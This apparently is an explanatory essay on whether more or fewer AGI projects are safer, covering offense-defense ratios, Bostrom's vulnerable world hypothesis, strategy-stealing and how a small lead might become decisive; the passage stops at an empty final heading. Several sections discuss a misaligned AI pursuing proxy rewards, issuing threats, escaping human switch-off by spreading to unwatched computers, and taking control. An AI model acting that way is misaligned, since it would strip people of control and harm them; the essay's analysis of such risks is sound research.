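# More AGI projects or fewer: the value of a lead and the risk of a race when attack is easier than defense

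## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that would match people at most cognitive work. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build one. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether the world would be safer with more of these projects, fewer, or a single one that a government runs or closely supervises. They also disagree about whether getting ahead is worth the race that trying to do so provokes.

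The choice between more and fewer AGI projects comes up in two forms. Someone with enough money and chips may have to decide whether to start another project at the frontier, among the most capable systems of the day. A government may have to decide whether to merge existing projects, which is called centralization. A new project usually starts behind and adds a competitor, whereas a merger pools the chips and staff of several firms and may create a leader larger than any of them was. An argument against starting another project is therefore not enough to justify a national one. "One project" also rarely means one in the world. The proposals discussed below concern the United States and its allies, and would leave China's developers separate.

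### The projects of late 2026

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are the busiest American developers. They released twelve large models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian daily Amar Ujala. None of them is far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and trailed it by three points on another index, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter.

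China's best-known developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Many of their systems are open-weight, so anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it privately. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was the only Chinese entry in a comparison of November's leading models in Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), which included it for its performance relative to its price. Observers disagree about whether these firms are at the frontier or just behind it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, called their performance "near-frontier" and attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If so, it is presumably much easier for these firms to stay close behind the leaders than to pass them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports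 that in August 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI differ. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, sets a higher bar in its *2024 Report to Congress*, where AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what most writers call superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

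The step from one to the other might be short. AI systems that can do AI research would help build better AI systems, which would do the research better still, and so on. This loop is usually called an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how fast it would run. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

An AGI project is an organization that trains its own frontier systems with the aim of matching people at most cognitive work. The company Anysphere does not qualify, because it built its coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A project's lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. The value of a lead depends on the pace of progress. Six months might mean a somewhat better chatbot in a slow period, but a different kind of system altogether in the middle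 of an intelligence explosion.

A race is a contest in which developers move faster, or spend less on safety, because a rival may build AGI first. Several companies developing AGI at the same time are in a race only if competition affects them in this way.

A misaligned system pursues unintended goals against its developers' wishes. Training might produce one because developers reward behavior that looks right, which is only a stand-in for what they want. A capable system may find a way to earn the reward that they never had in mind. Even when the system behaves exactly as they wanted, many different goals could have produced that behavior, and the difference may show only later, in situations unlike those in training.

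A power grab is the illegitimate seizure of a state by people who control advanced AI, with a coup as the standard case. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a plotter would want an AI system that does exactly what its controllers tell it to do.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority to both dominate all rivals and stop them from catching up. A company with the best model and most of the market has only an ordinary commercial lead if competitors can still copy the model next year and no government has to obey the company.

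### Four ways for it to go wrong

Most of the disagreement concerns four bad outcomes, and the number of projects could push each of them up or down.

The first risk is that a misaligned system takes control. Every project that trains very capable systems makes its own attempt at alignment, and one bad failure in any of them might be enough. Rivals also push each other to move faster. But competition can also improve safety, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Competing firms have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to sell safer products where customers can tell the difference.

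The people in charge of a project might also seize power. Merging projects looks dangerous here because a single project would have no domestic competitor with similar systems, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty, meaning an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The project would also be closer to the government, which would remove a check on both. Having more projects would create more independent centers of power, but also more small groups of people who might be tempted to seize it.

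Rival states might fight, since Rendall and colleagues point out that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars in the past, attacking because they expected the balance to worsen. A merged American project might alarm China enough to provoke a response. Forethought gives the example of a blockade of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But pooling computing power might also lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead has less reason to rush.

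The last risk is that a worse actor wins. Who counts as worse depends on who is judging. American writers usually mean the Chinese Communist Party, but a terrorist group with stolen model weights would also count, and so would a company that skipped its safety work. A merged project has fewer separate systems to break into and could draw on government security. But it is also a more attractive target, and bureaucracy might slow it down enough to lose the race.

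These outcomes do not all favor the same answer. Hadshar and Davidson ask whether we should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely both to beat China and to become a dictatorship, or one in which both are less likely. Someone who most fears misalignment will weigh the same facts differently from someone who most fears a coup.

### How the debate developed

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual starting point. Rendall and colleagues cite it for two ideas that have shaped the discussion since. The first is that the state or other group that reaches superintelligence first might be able to take over the world. The second is that rivals who see this coming might go to war to prevent it.

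Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a policy for one side on the first idea. In *Situational Awareness*, his essay series of June 2024, he argued that the democracies must stay ahead of China, partly because superintelligence would bring military supremacy and partly because a lead is a safety margin. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its systems without falling behind. The safety argument depends on the leader actually using the lead this way, which is a claim about behavior and needs its own evidence.

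The first recommendation in the USCC's report to Congress that November was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The USCC asked for multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a defense rating that would give the AI supply chain national priority. These measures would speed up several firms without merging them into the single secret laboratory that the comparison suggests. The recommendation contains nothing on alignment or safety testing. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that the Congress and administration receiving it had little appetite for regulating AI.

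Hadshar and Davidson published their note two weeks after the commissioners' report, and it remains the most direct treatment of the choice. Their strongest conclusion is that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing Western AGI development would be good or bad, and that anyone who feels very confident it would be good is mistaken. They tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The gains look small to them because China would probably speed up in response and try harder to steal model weights, regulation could temper the race among Western firms, and the government could secure several projects as well as one. None of the plans they had seen for keeping a single project honest looked nearly robust enough, and they ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful.

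The conclusion against merger depends on a particular view of which risk is largest. Forethought labels the note rough, and its two authors had not modeled the trade-off between the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many in the field do, and they say that a higher estimate for AI takeover or for the spread of world-ending weapons could outweigh their concern about concentrated power. Their guess would also change if only a centralized project could keep its weights safe, or if China turned out to be unable to speed up.

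They make a good case that merger is a choice, not inevitable. One argument for its inevitability is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. But if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Three can survive if revenue exceeds three times the cost. Rising costs therefore make fewer projects likely, but not necessarily just one, and antitrust law tends to discourage monopoly. Government involvement need not mean merger either, since a state can contract with several firms, as it does for weapons.

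Events since then fit this. The nearest thing to an AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and which American officials compare to the original in urgency and ambition. But it is a science program and does not merge any AI companies. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, most of them led by universities and national laboratories, to apply AI to fields such as nuclear energy and new materials.

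The argument has also moved away from a simple choice between racing and merging. RAND, a policy research institute, now advises the United States to preserve its options because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists tools for verifying possible international agreements among the things this approach would fund. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for pacing the frontier as a whole, and in a second essay he set out what legislation should include, as Zvi reported in *AI #197*. A speed limit or safety duty that binds every project doesn't change the number of projects, but it may matter more than that number. Hadshar and Davidson think that whether there is one project or several makes much less difference than how well either arrangement is governed. Several projects that need a central body's approval before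 they train a significantly stronger system might be safer than an unchecked monopoly. A single project confined to basic training and safety tests, with private companies selling access to its models, might be safer than an unregulated race.

### Two conditions that people run together

Arguments about the number of projects often rest on the idea that AI is a weapon nobody can stop, which combines two separate claims. One is that conditions are offense-dominant, meaning that an attacker can defeat a defender who has equal or greater resources. The other is that a small lead is decisive, meaning that being weeks or months ahead is enough to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage over the follower.

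Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose that AI makes it cheap to design a lethal virus, while vaccines remain slow and expensive. A small group could then do terrible harm to a much richer state, perhaps with a model well behind the frontier, but it still wouldn't rule anyone afterwards. Now suppose that the leading country builds an impenetrable missile shield a few months before its rival can. The shield is defensive, but it would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent, so those few months might determine which country dominates the other. Both conditions could also hold at once, or neither.

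Aschenbrenner asserts both offense dominance and the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, for different reasons. He bases the first on the claim that destruction has become cheaper throughout history and will continue to do so. The second rests on the speed of progress, since he says a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Hadshar and Davidson keep the two ideas further apart. They cite offense dominance as a reason to worry about stolen model weights, because theft would then put devastating weapons within reach of more people. They discuss decisive strategic advantage in an appendix, as a possible reason why one project might end up with all the power whatever governments intended. The two ideas also need different evidence. A study of how often hackers beat defenders is little help in estimating how many months a follower needs to catch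 up, and measuring the gap between American and Chinese models is no help in judging whether anyone could stop a virus.

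## When attack beats defense, and whether AI makes it so

The damage one dangerous AGI project could do depends partly on how hard it is for everyone else to stop it. A few careful projects might contain a reckless one if defense is easy, but if attack is easy enough, careful people could control nearly all of the world's AI and still fail to stop a reckless project.

### The balance as a ratio

The offense-defense balance is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. Political scientists first developed the idea for ground wars. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, invert this ratio, so a higher number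 means attack is easier, and extend it to other kinds of conflict, such as breaking into computers.

Suppose a terrorist group spends $10 million on an attack with the help of a stolen AI model. If the ratio of defense cost to attack cost is 1, defenders need $10 million to stop it. At a ratio of 3 they need $30 million, which a government can find easily. At a ratio of 100 they need $1 billion, and they may need that much again for every other kind of attack they can't rule out. Defending against fifty kinds would then cost $50 billion, while the attackers would still have spent only $10 million.

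The ratio also determines how much of the world's AI defenders must control. If defense takes R times the resources of attack, defenders need at least R/(R+1) of the total. That is half at a ratio of 1, three quarters at a ratio of 3, and 99 percent at a ratio of 100. A rogue project with a tenth of the world's computing power would lose at a ratio of 3, but one with only 2 percent would win at a ratio of 100.

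The value of an additional good project depends on this ratio. If all projects are the same size and one goes bad, containing it takes one good project at a ratio of 1, three at a ratio of 3, and a hundred at a ratio of 100. At low ratios, an additional good project is useful protection. At a ratio of 100, no realistic number of good projects would be enough, and the priority is to keep the bad one from existing. Ratios of 3 and 100 are both offense-dominant, but they require very different policies. This calculation favors the defenders because it assumes that rival projects reach the same capability at the same time and pool their efforts.

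The idea goes back to Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article on the security dilemma Garfinkel and Dafoe call foundational. The dilemma is that the forces a state buys to protect itself also frighten its neighbors, who then buy more. Jervis argued that easier attack makes this worse, because states feel more threatened and more tempted to attack preventively. Simple arithmetic shows the effect on an arms race. Suppose two states each want only to offset what the other adds, and that new troops can attack as well as defend. If one defending division can hold off three attacking ones, a state needs three new divisions to offset its rival's nine, the rival then needs one to offset those three, and the build-up soon stops. If it takes three defending divisions to hold off one, a single new division leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, until one state runs out of money or starts a war.

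Jervis also treated the advantage of moving first as part of the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann think it is separate, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. For example, two air forces might find it easy to defend against each other once their planes are flying, but whichever strikes first could destroy the other's planes on the ground.

States are sometimes better off when attack is easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter. They do worst in the middle, where deterrence requires a large army and wars are big. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and do little damage. This last result is hard to apply to engineered diseases, because a pandemic could be quick and still kill billions.

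### Three claims that sound alike

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the balance between attack and defense can only be defined for a particular objective, kind of conflict and set of actors. In arguments about AI, "attack beats defense" could mean that destroying humanity, or taking control away from it, is easier than protecting it. It could also mean that one state can disarm another by striking first. Or it could apply to a single domain, for instance that breaking into software is easier than securing it, or that spreading a disease is easier than containing it.

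None of these claims implies the others. Attack beats defense in nuclear war because missiles are extremely hard to shoot down, but a first strike is still a terrible idea while the other side has submarines that could retaliate. Criminals break into computers all the time without threatening humanity's survival, because victims can restore backups and banks can absorb the losses. Humanity could also make its software perfectly secure and still be wiped out by a biological virus. Someone who wants to destroy humanity can choose the method, so good defenses in most domains are not enough if an attack in one undefended domain could kill everyone.

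### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defense can change a great deal when both sides do more of what they are already doing. The balance is therefore not a fixed property of a technology, though people often talk about it as if it were.

Their model of software uses zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero-days. For a system with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

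| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero-day | Defender's effort divided by that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 | 100 | about 1 |

The offense-defense ratio in the last column rises from 9 to 25 and then falls to 1, although the software and the methods haven't changed. When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, which benefits the attacker. As both search more, the defender eventually misses very few. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

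Garfinkel and Dafoe also find this pattern in ground invasions, where growing forces on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. A defender who doesn't know where the attack will come has to spread troops along the whole front, while the attacker can concentrate. In an example with ten points along the front, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through, and one unit is the most troops a single point can usefully hold. If each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through; this rises to 1.2 units when each side has three, and falls to zero when each has five. France's Maginot Line in 1940 did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the war might have gone notably better for the defense if both sides had had twice the resources.

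This pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold: the defender can hold any point it fully covers, it can cover every point with enough investment, some lower level of investment leaves gaps the attacker can exploit, and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the requirement that defenders can cover everything. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its missile and the two sides fire equal numbers, on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 200 out of a thousand, which is more than any ship can survive. A ship could in principle surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

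Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work, and it is unclear whether pathogens would favor attack or defense. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, and someone with an advanced AI system might be able to design new diseases faster than anyone could make vaccines. Defenders would then seem to face an endless series of new threats. But clean indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen yet. If such measures are cheap enough to use everywhere, biology might eventually favor defense, though until then an attacker needs only one disease that gets through.

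### What AI does to software, and why early access helps

In the model, automated tools for finding software flaws have the same effect as greater effort by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected AI to help attackers for a while and defenders in the long run, provided that the tools find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. They add that defenders could benefit sooner if both sides use similar tools, because the two sides will then tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that the defender has also found is useless to the attacker. This is a small argument for everyone having comparable AI models, since an attacker with a very different model might find flaws that the defender's tools never would.

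Nobody knows how far along this path we are, because nobody knows how many flaws are left to find. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so fixing the ones defenders discover does little to reduce the number attackers can exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study that supports his argument but doesn't settle it. If he is right, most software at the time he wrote was in the top row of the table, where more effort on both sides helps the attacker.

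A developer can help defenders by giving them a new model first. Suppose both sides can find 10 of the 100 flaws with existing tools, and the new model lets its users find 90. If everyone gets it at once, attackers can expect nine zero-days, the same as before. If only defenders get it, attackers with the old tools can expect one. The advantage disappears once attackers have the model too, unless defenders have used the interval to find more flaws, raising their total from 90 to 99.

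Once someone finds a flaw, someone still has to write the fix, and then hospitals, water companies and everyone else affected have to install it. Many are slow to do so, and the fix itself can show attackers where the flaw was. A few weeks of early access might be enough for a browser that updates itself but nearly useless for a power station.

Giving defenders a head start is harder when several projects are close together. A developer can give defenders three months only if no rival releases an equally capable model sooner, so the project least willing to wait determines how long the head start lasts. Requiring all the projects to wait would solve this problem, and so would merging them. But many governments reportedly stockpile zero-days for their own operations, and a government that supervised a merged project might withhold from defenders some of the flaws the project found.

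### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An attack might also be so easy and so destructive that being slightly better at defense hardly matters. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

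His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists couldn't have kept that secret for long, and sooner or later people would have started destroying cities, some of them out of curiosity. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have such weapons. We are safer because the bomb is hard to build, even though defending a city against it is very difficult. This kind of catastrophe therefore requires both a high offense-defense ratio and an attack that many people can carry out.

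Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

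How easy an attack must be to threaten civilization depends on how much harm it does. If five moderately skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a virus that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. The number of people with access also matters. If one person in a million would release such a virus when able to, the expected number of releases is 0.001 when a thousand people have access and 100 when a hundred million do.

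Bostrom's hypothesis also covers cases in which nobody is trying to destroy anything. He imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and would have needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait. An AGI project could reason the same way if it thinks its own next system is probably safe and its rival's probably isn't.

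He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers two general remedies, extremely effective policing, including real-time surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He says these considerations don't settle whether such changes would be desirable overall, since a surveillance state has its own dangers.

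The hypothesis is a reason to want fewer people to have dangerous capabilities, which isn't quite the same as wanting fewer AGI projects. One project that publishes its model weights could give more people the means to attack than ten projects that keep theirs secret. Merging the American projects also wouldn't end the semi-anarchic condition, because China's projects would remain.

Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes how a similar situation could arise with AGI. Large organizations make most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams follow soon after with far fewer resources, and the large organizations are not well equipped to keep secrets from a determined thief. If unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, many people might be able to build it before anyone can build a safe version. Even if safe AGI comes first, it might be unable to protect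 us from unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards.

### Can defenders copy the attacker's strategy?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed a "strategy-stealing assumption" that would make this less worrying. He assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much. The name comes from a type of proof in game theory in which one player wins by adopting the other's plan. If the assumption holds, and people with aligned AI systems start with 99 percent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. The ratio is then close to 1, and a misaligned system that starts with a small share of resources gains only a similarly small share of influence.

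The strategy-stealing assumption can fail in several ways, which *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* groups by cause. Some goals are easier to pursue than others. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue something we can check, such as profit or territory, than ones that pursue a good future for humanity. It is also easier to get allies to coordinate around simple goals. Some human values require living humans to work out what they want, so pursuing those values means keeping people alive, which a misaligned system doesn't have to do.

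Threats are another problem for the strategy-stealing argument, which works in zero-sum games, where whatever one side loses the other gains. Real conflicts aren't zero-sum, and an AI system whose goals don't include human welfare can threaten to destroy things that people value. People could make the same threat, but it might be less credible because they would hate to carry it out. Humans may also fail to use the strategies available to them because they are shortsighted or trust the wrong AI system.

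Even where the assumption holds, it concerns competition for influence and resources, and we can't infer much from it about destruction. Defenders can respond to an attacker who builds factories by building their own, but releasing a second lethal virus won't save anybody from the first. The ratio could be close to 1 in economic competition while being 100 in biological war.

### Is human survival offense-favored?

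People who think attack is easier than defense usually start from how fragile humans are. A person is easy to kill and can't be restored, whereas an AI system can keep copies of itself. People also care about their families, so an attacker who could credibly threaten them might gain control of a government without killing many people. Engineered pandemics and large numbers of small autonomous weapons both seem hard to stop. Protection often fails even for a few heavily guarded people. Assassins have killed four of the 45 people who have been US president.

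The record of assassinations is weak evidence, because killing one very visible person is far easier than killing eight billion people spread over every continent, which would be very hard with today's technology. An attacker who only wants control doesn't need to kill everyone, so the point about extortion is stronger. But extortion works only if the victims expect to be safer after giving in, and nuclear states have threatened one another for decades without any of them handing over its government.

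The argument from fragility also leaves out how defenders could use AI. Human bodies would stay fragile, but AI might help doctors detect a new disease within days and design a vaccine soon afterwards. A misaligned system would have weak points too, because at least at first it would need data centers, chips and electricity that people own and can switch off. This protection would weaken if the system spread to computers that nobody was watching or acquired robots to run its own power supply.

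Those who find these replies unconvincing often say that the defense most likely to work is controlling who can train powerful systems, for example by restricting advanced chips. They may be right, but a common rule could impose that control without merging the projects.

The worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders seems best founded for disease, where an attack could spread by itself and defenders might have only weeks to respond. The general claim that any attacker with AI beats any defender with AI is much weaker.

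### What a test can show about the balance

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders and experts for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. None expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change relations between states. The paper leaves open how far AI will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and gives shifts in the offense-defense balance as one reason the answer matters. Pruet and colleagues think AI developers have to supply much of the missing technical information, as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War.

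Most tests of AI systems measure capability, which is not enough to determine whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. An evaluator might have a model attack a simulated company network and count how many steps of the attack it completes. If this year's model gets further than last year's, attack has become easier. But if nobody is defending the network, the test doesn't measure how much the model would help defenders. Evaluators would learn more by also giving the model to a team of defenders and checking whether the attackers do better or worse than when neither side had it.

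Biology has the same problem. A randomized trial can compare the laboratory work of novices given an AI model with that of novices given only a search engine. If the novices with the model do much better, it has made part of an attack easier, but the trial doesn't measure whether AI speeds up vaccine development as much. If they do no better, the result is reassuring about novices using that generation of models. A trained team might still gain a lot from the same model, and novices might gain more from the next one.

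Capability matters even when the ratio of attack cost to defense cost stays the same. Suppose AI cuts the cost of both attack and defense by 90%. An attack that used to cost $100 million now costs $10 million, so many more groups can afford it. Defenders pay a tenth as much to stop each attack but may face more than ten times as many. Whether they are better off depends on how much of the defense they have to buy again for each attack. They need another interceptor for every missile, but a single software fix protects against everyone who would have used the same flaw.

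## How a small lead could become decisive, and what erodes it

If one project builds AGI three months before anyone else, its lead would be decisive only if it could do three things before the follower catches up. It would have to turn the lead into a large gap in capability, use that gap to gain weapons or wealth, and gain enough of them to control people who resist.

### From months to capability

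Suppose AI capability, measured for example by the length of task a system can finish on its own, doubles every four months. A developer with a three-month lead is then ahead by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. When the follower's system can do a job that takes a person one day, the leader's can do one that takes nearly two. That advantage is worth a lot of money, but it wouldn't let anyone dominate a rival state.

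If the leader's systems then take over AI research and speed it up tenfold while the follower continues at the old pace, after one month the leader has made ten months of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one. The gap has grown from 3 months of progress at the old rate to 12, which means the leader's system can manage work 8 times as long as the follower's can. After two months the gap is 21 months, a factor of 38, and after three it is 30 months, a factor of about 180. At that point, if the follower's system can manage a day of work, the leader's can manage more than eight months.

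At this point the follower reaches the level from which the leader took off, and its own research speeds up tenfold. Both sides now make as much progress in a month as they used to make in ten, so the gap stops growing but stays at 30 months of progress at the old pace, although the follower has never been more than three months behind on the calendar. It catches up only if the leader slows down or hits a limit, and by then the leader may have used its advantage to do something irreversible.

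In general, the factor is 2 raised to the power of the lead in months, times the speed-up, divided by four. Doubling the speed-up therefore has the same effect as doubling the lead:

| Speed-up of AI research | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 4.8 | 23 |
| 10 times | 5.7 | 180 | 33,000 |

The bottom row is probably too high. Ten times as much thinking doesn't give ten times as much progress if researchers have to wait for experiments to run on the same chips as before. The bottom row also assumes that the speed-up lasts. If it hits a limit after one month, the gap peaks at a factor of about 8, and the follower reaches the same limit three months after the leader. And being able to work alone for eight months instead of a day doesn't make a system 180 times better at winning a war.

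### From capability to weapons

If the leader's systems design a missile interceptor that hardly ever misses, someone still has to manufacture it in large numbers, test it against real missiles, install it around cities and bases, and train crews to use it. All of this takes time, and rivals may be able to watch much of it from space. They could respond without matching the interceptor, by building cheap decoys or more missiles than the leader has interceptors. These countermeasures may need much less advanced AI than the interceptor did.

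Factories are especially slow to build. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers. If AI made construction ten times faster, a chip factory would still take three to eight months, so a leader with a three-month lead could barely finish one before the follower caught up.

Hacking avoids most of these delays because it needs no factory or test range. If the leader's systems can break into a rival's networks, they might also sabotage the rival's AI development while the lead lasts, so a lead of a few months seems most likely to be decisive through hacking. But the rival can disconnect its most important computers once it notices, and a plan to disable all of the rival's nuclear missiles has to work the first time. A government that expected to disable 95 percent of them would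 still have to worry about retaliation with the rest.

### From capability to wealth

A lead could also make one country so much richer than another that the poorer one never catches up. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage and models how it might arise between a leading and a following economy. He assumes AI can replace human labor completely, so an economy that runs more AI systems effectively has more workers.

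The model follows three gaps between the two economies. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much work they have AI do, and the hardware gap, h, is the difference in their capacity to run it. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two sides are equal. Together with any difference in other capital, x and z determine the income gap, y. The gaps change over time as follows:

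- Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·z
- Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z, minus a penalty if deployment gets ahead of hardware
- Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. β is how much developers learn from running AI at scale, ρ is how much AI use grows as AI improves, and μ is how much extra income goes into chips and data centers. If hardware is scarce, developers learn only from the AI they can run. The three λ terms determine how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the follower's imitation and investment shrink the gap. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion.

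The sign of λx determines whether a small lead grows or shrinks. A three-month head start from the middle of Sytsma's range would put the leader's technology about 13 percent ahead. If λx is −0.14, the gap halves every five years and soon hardly matters. If λx is 0.5, the highest value he tried, the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and its rival's doubles about every 17 months. The leader's technology is then seven times better after five and a half years and 55 times better after seven, even if deployment adds nothing.

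The gap can also grow when λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, so that learning from deployment outpaces imitation. In one of Sytsma's examples, the leader pulls away even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower. Both β and ρ are 0.9, so their product is 0.81, while both λ terms are −0.2, so their product is 0.04.

Scarce hardware can keep the gap limited. In another example, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. With unlimited chips the gap would grow, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce chips, it grows only if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). At μ = 0.05 these are 0.01 and 0.015, so the gap stays limited. But if the leader invests twice as much of its extra income in hardware, μ rises to 0.1, the values become 0.02 and 0.0075, and the gap grows. A chip shortage slows the leader at first, but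 it can protect the lead later if only the leader can afford to build more hardware.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. After a three-month head start, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of the runs where investment responds quickly, and in 39 percent of those where it responds slowly. After a 24-month head start, the figures were 62 and 58 percent. With a 100-fold gap, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year. The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. In the remaining runs, the gap was technically growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

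These percentages reflect Sytsma's assumptions and are not real-world probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of his runs assumed that a lead in technology reinforces itself, and those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. He also derived the upper limit for a case in which only the leader automates AI research. If the follower automates its own research three months later, as in the arithmetic above, there is no obvious reason for the gap to keep compounding for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if the follower's catch-up efforts grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would level off, though it might still be very large.

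*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short essay about the same model, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though a few runs took only three. A follower might therefore have years to respond, but the response may not work. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer, then does everything it can to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The strongest version of this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12 percent of those with one. Acting earlier helped, often more than acting more forcefully later.

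### From power to dominance

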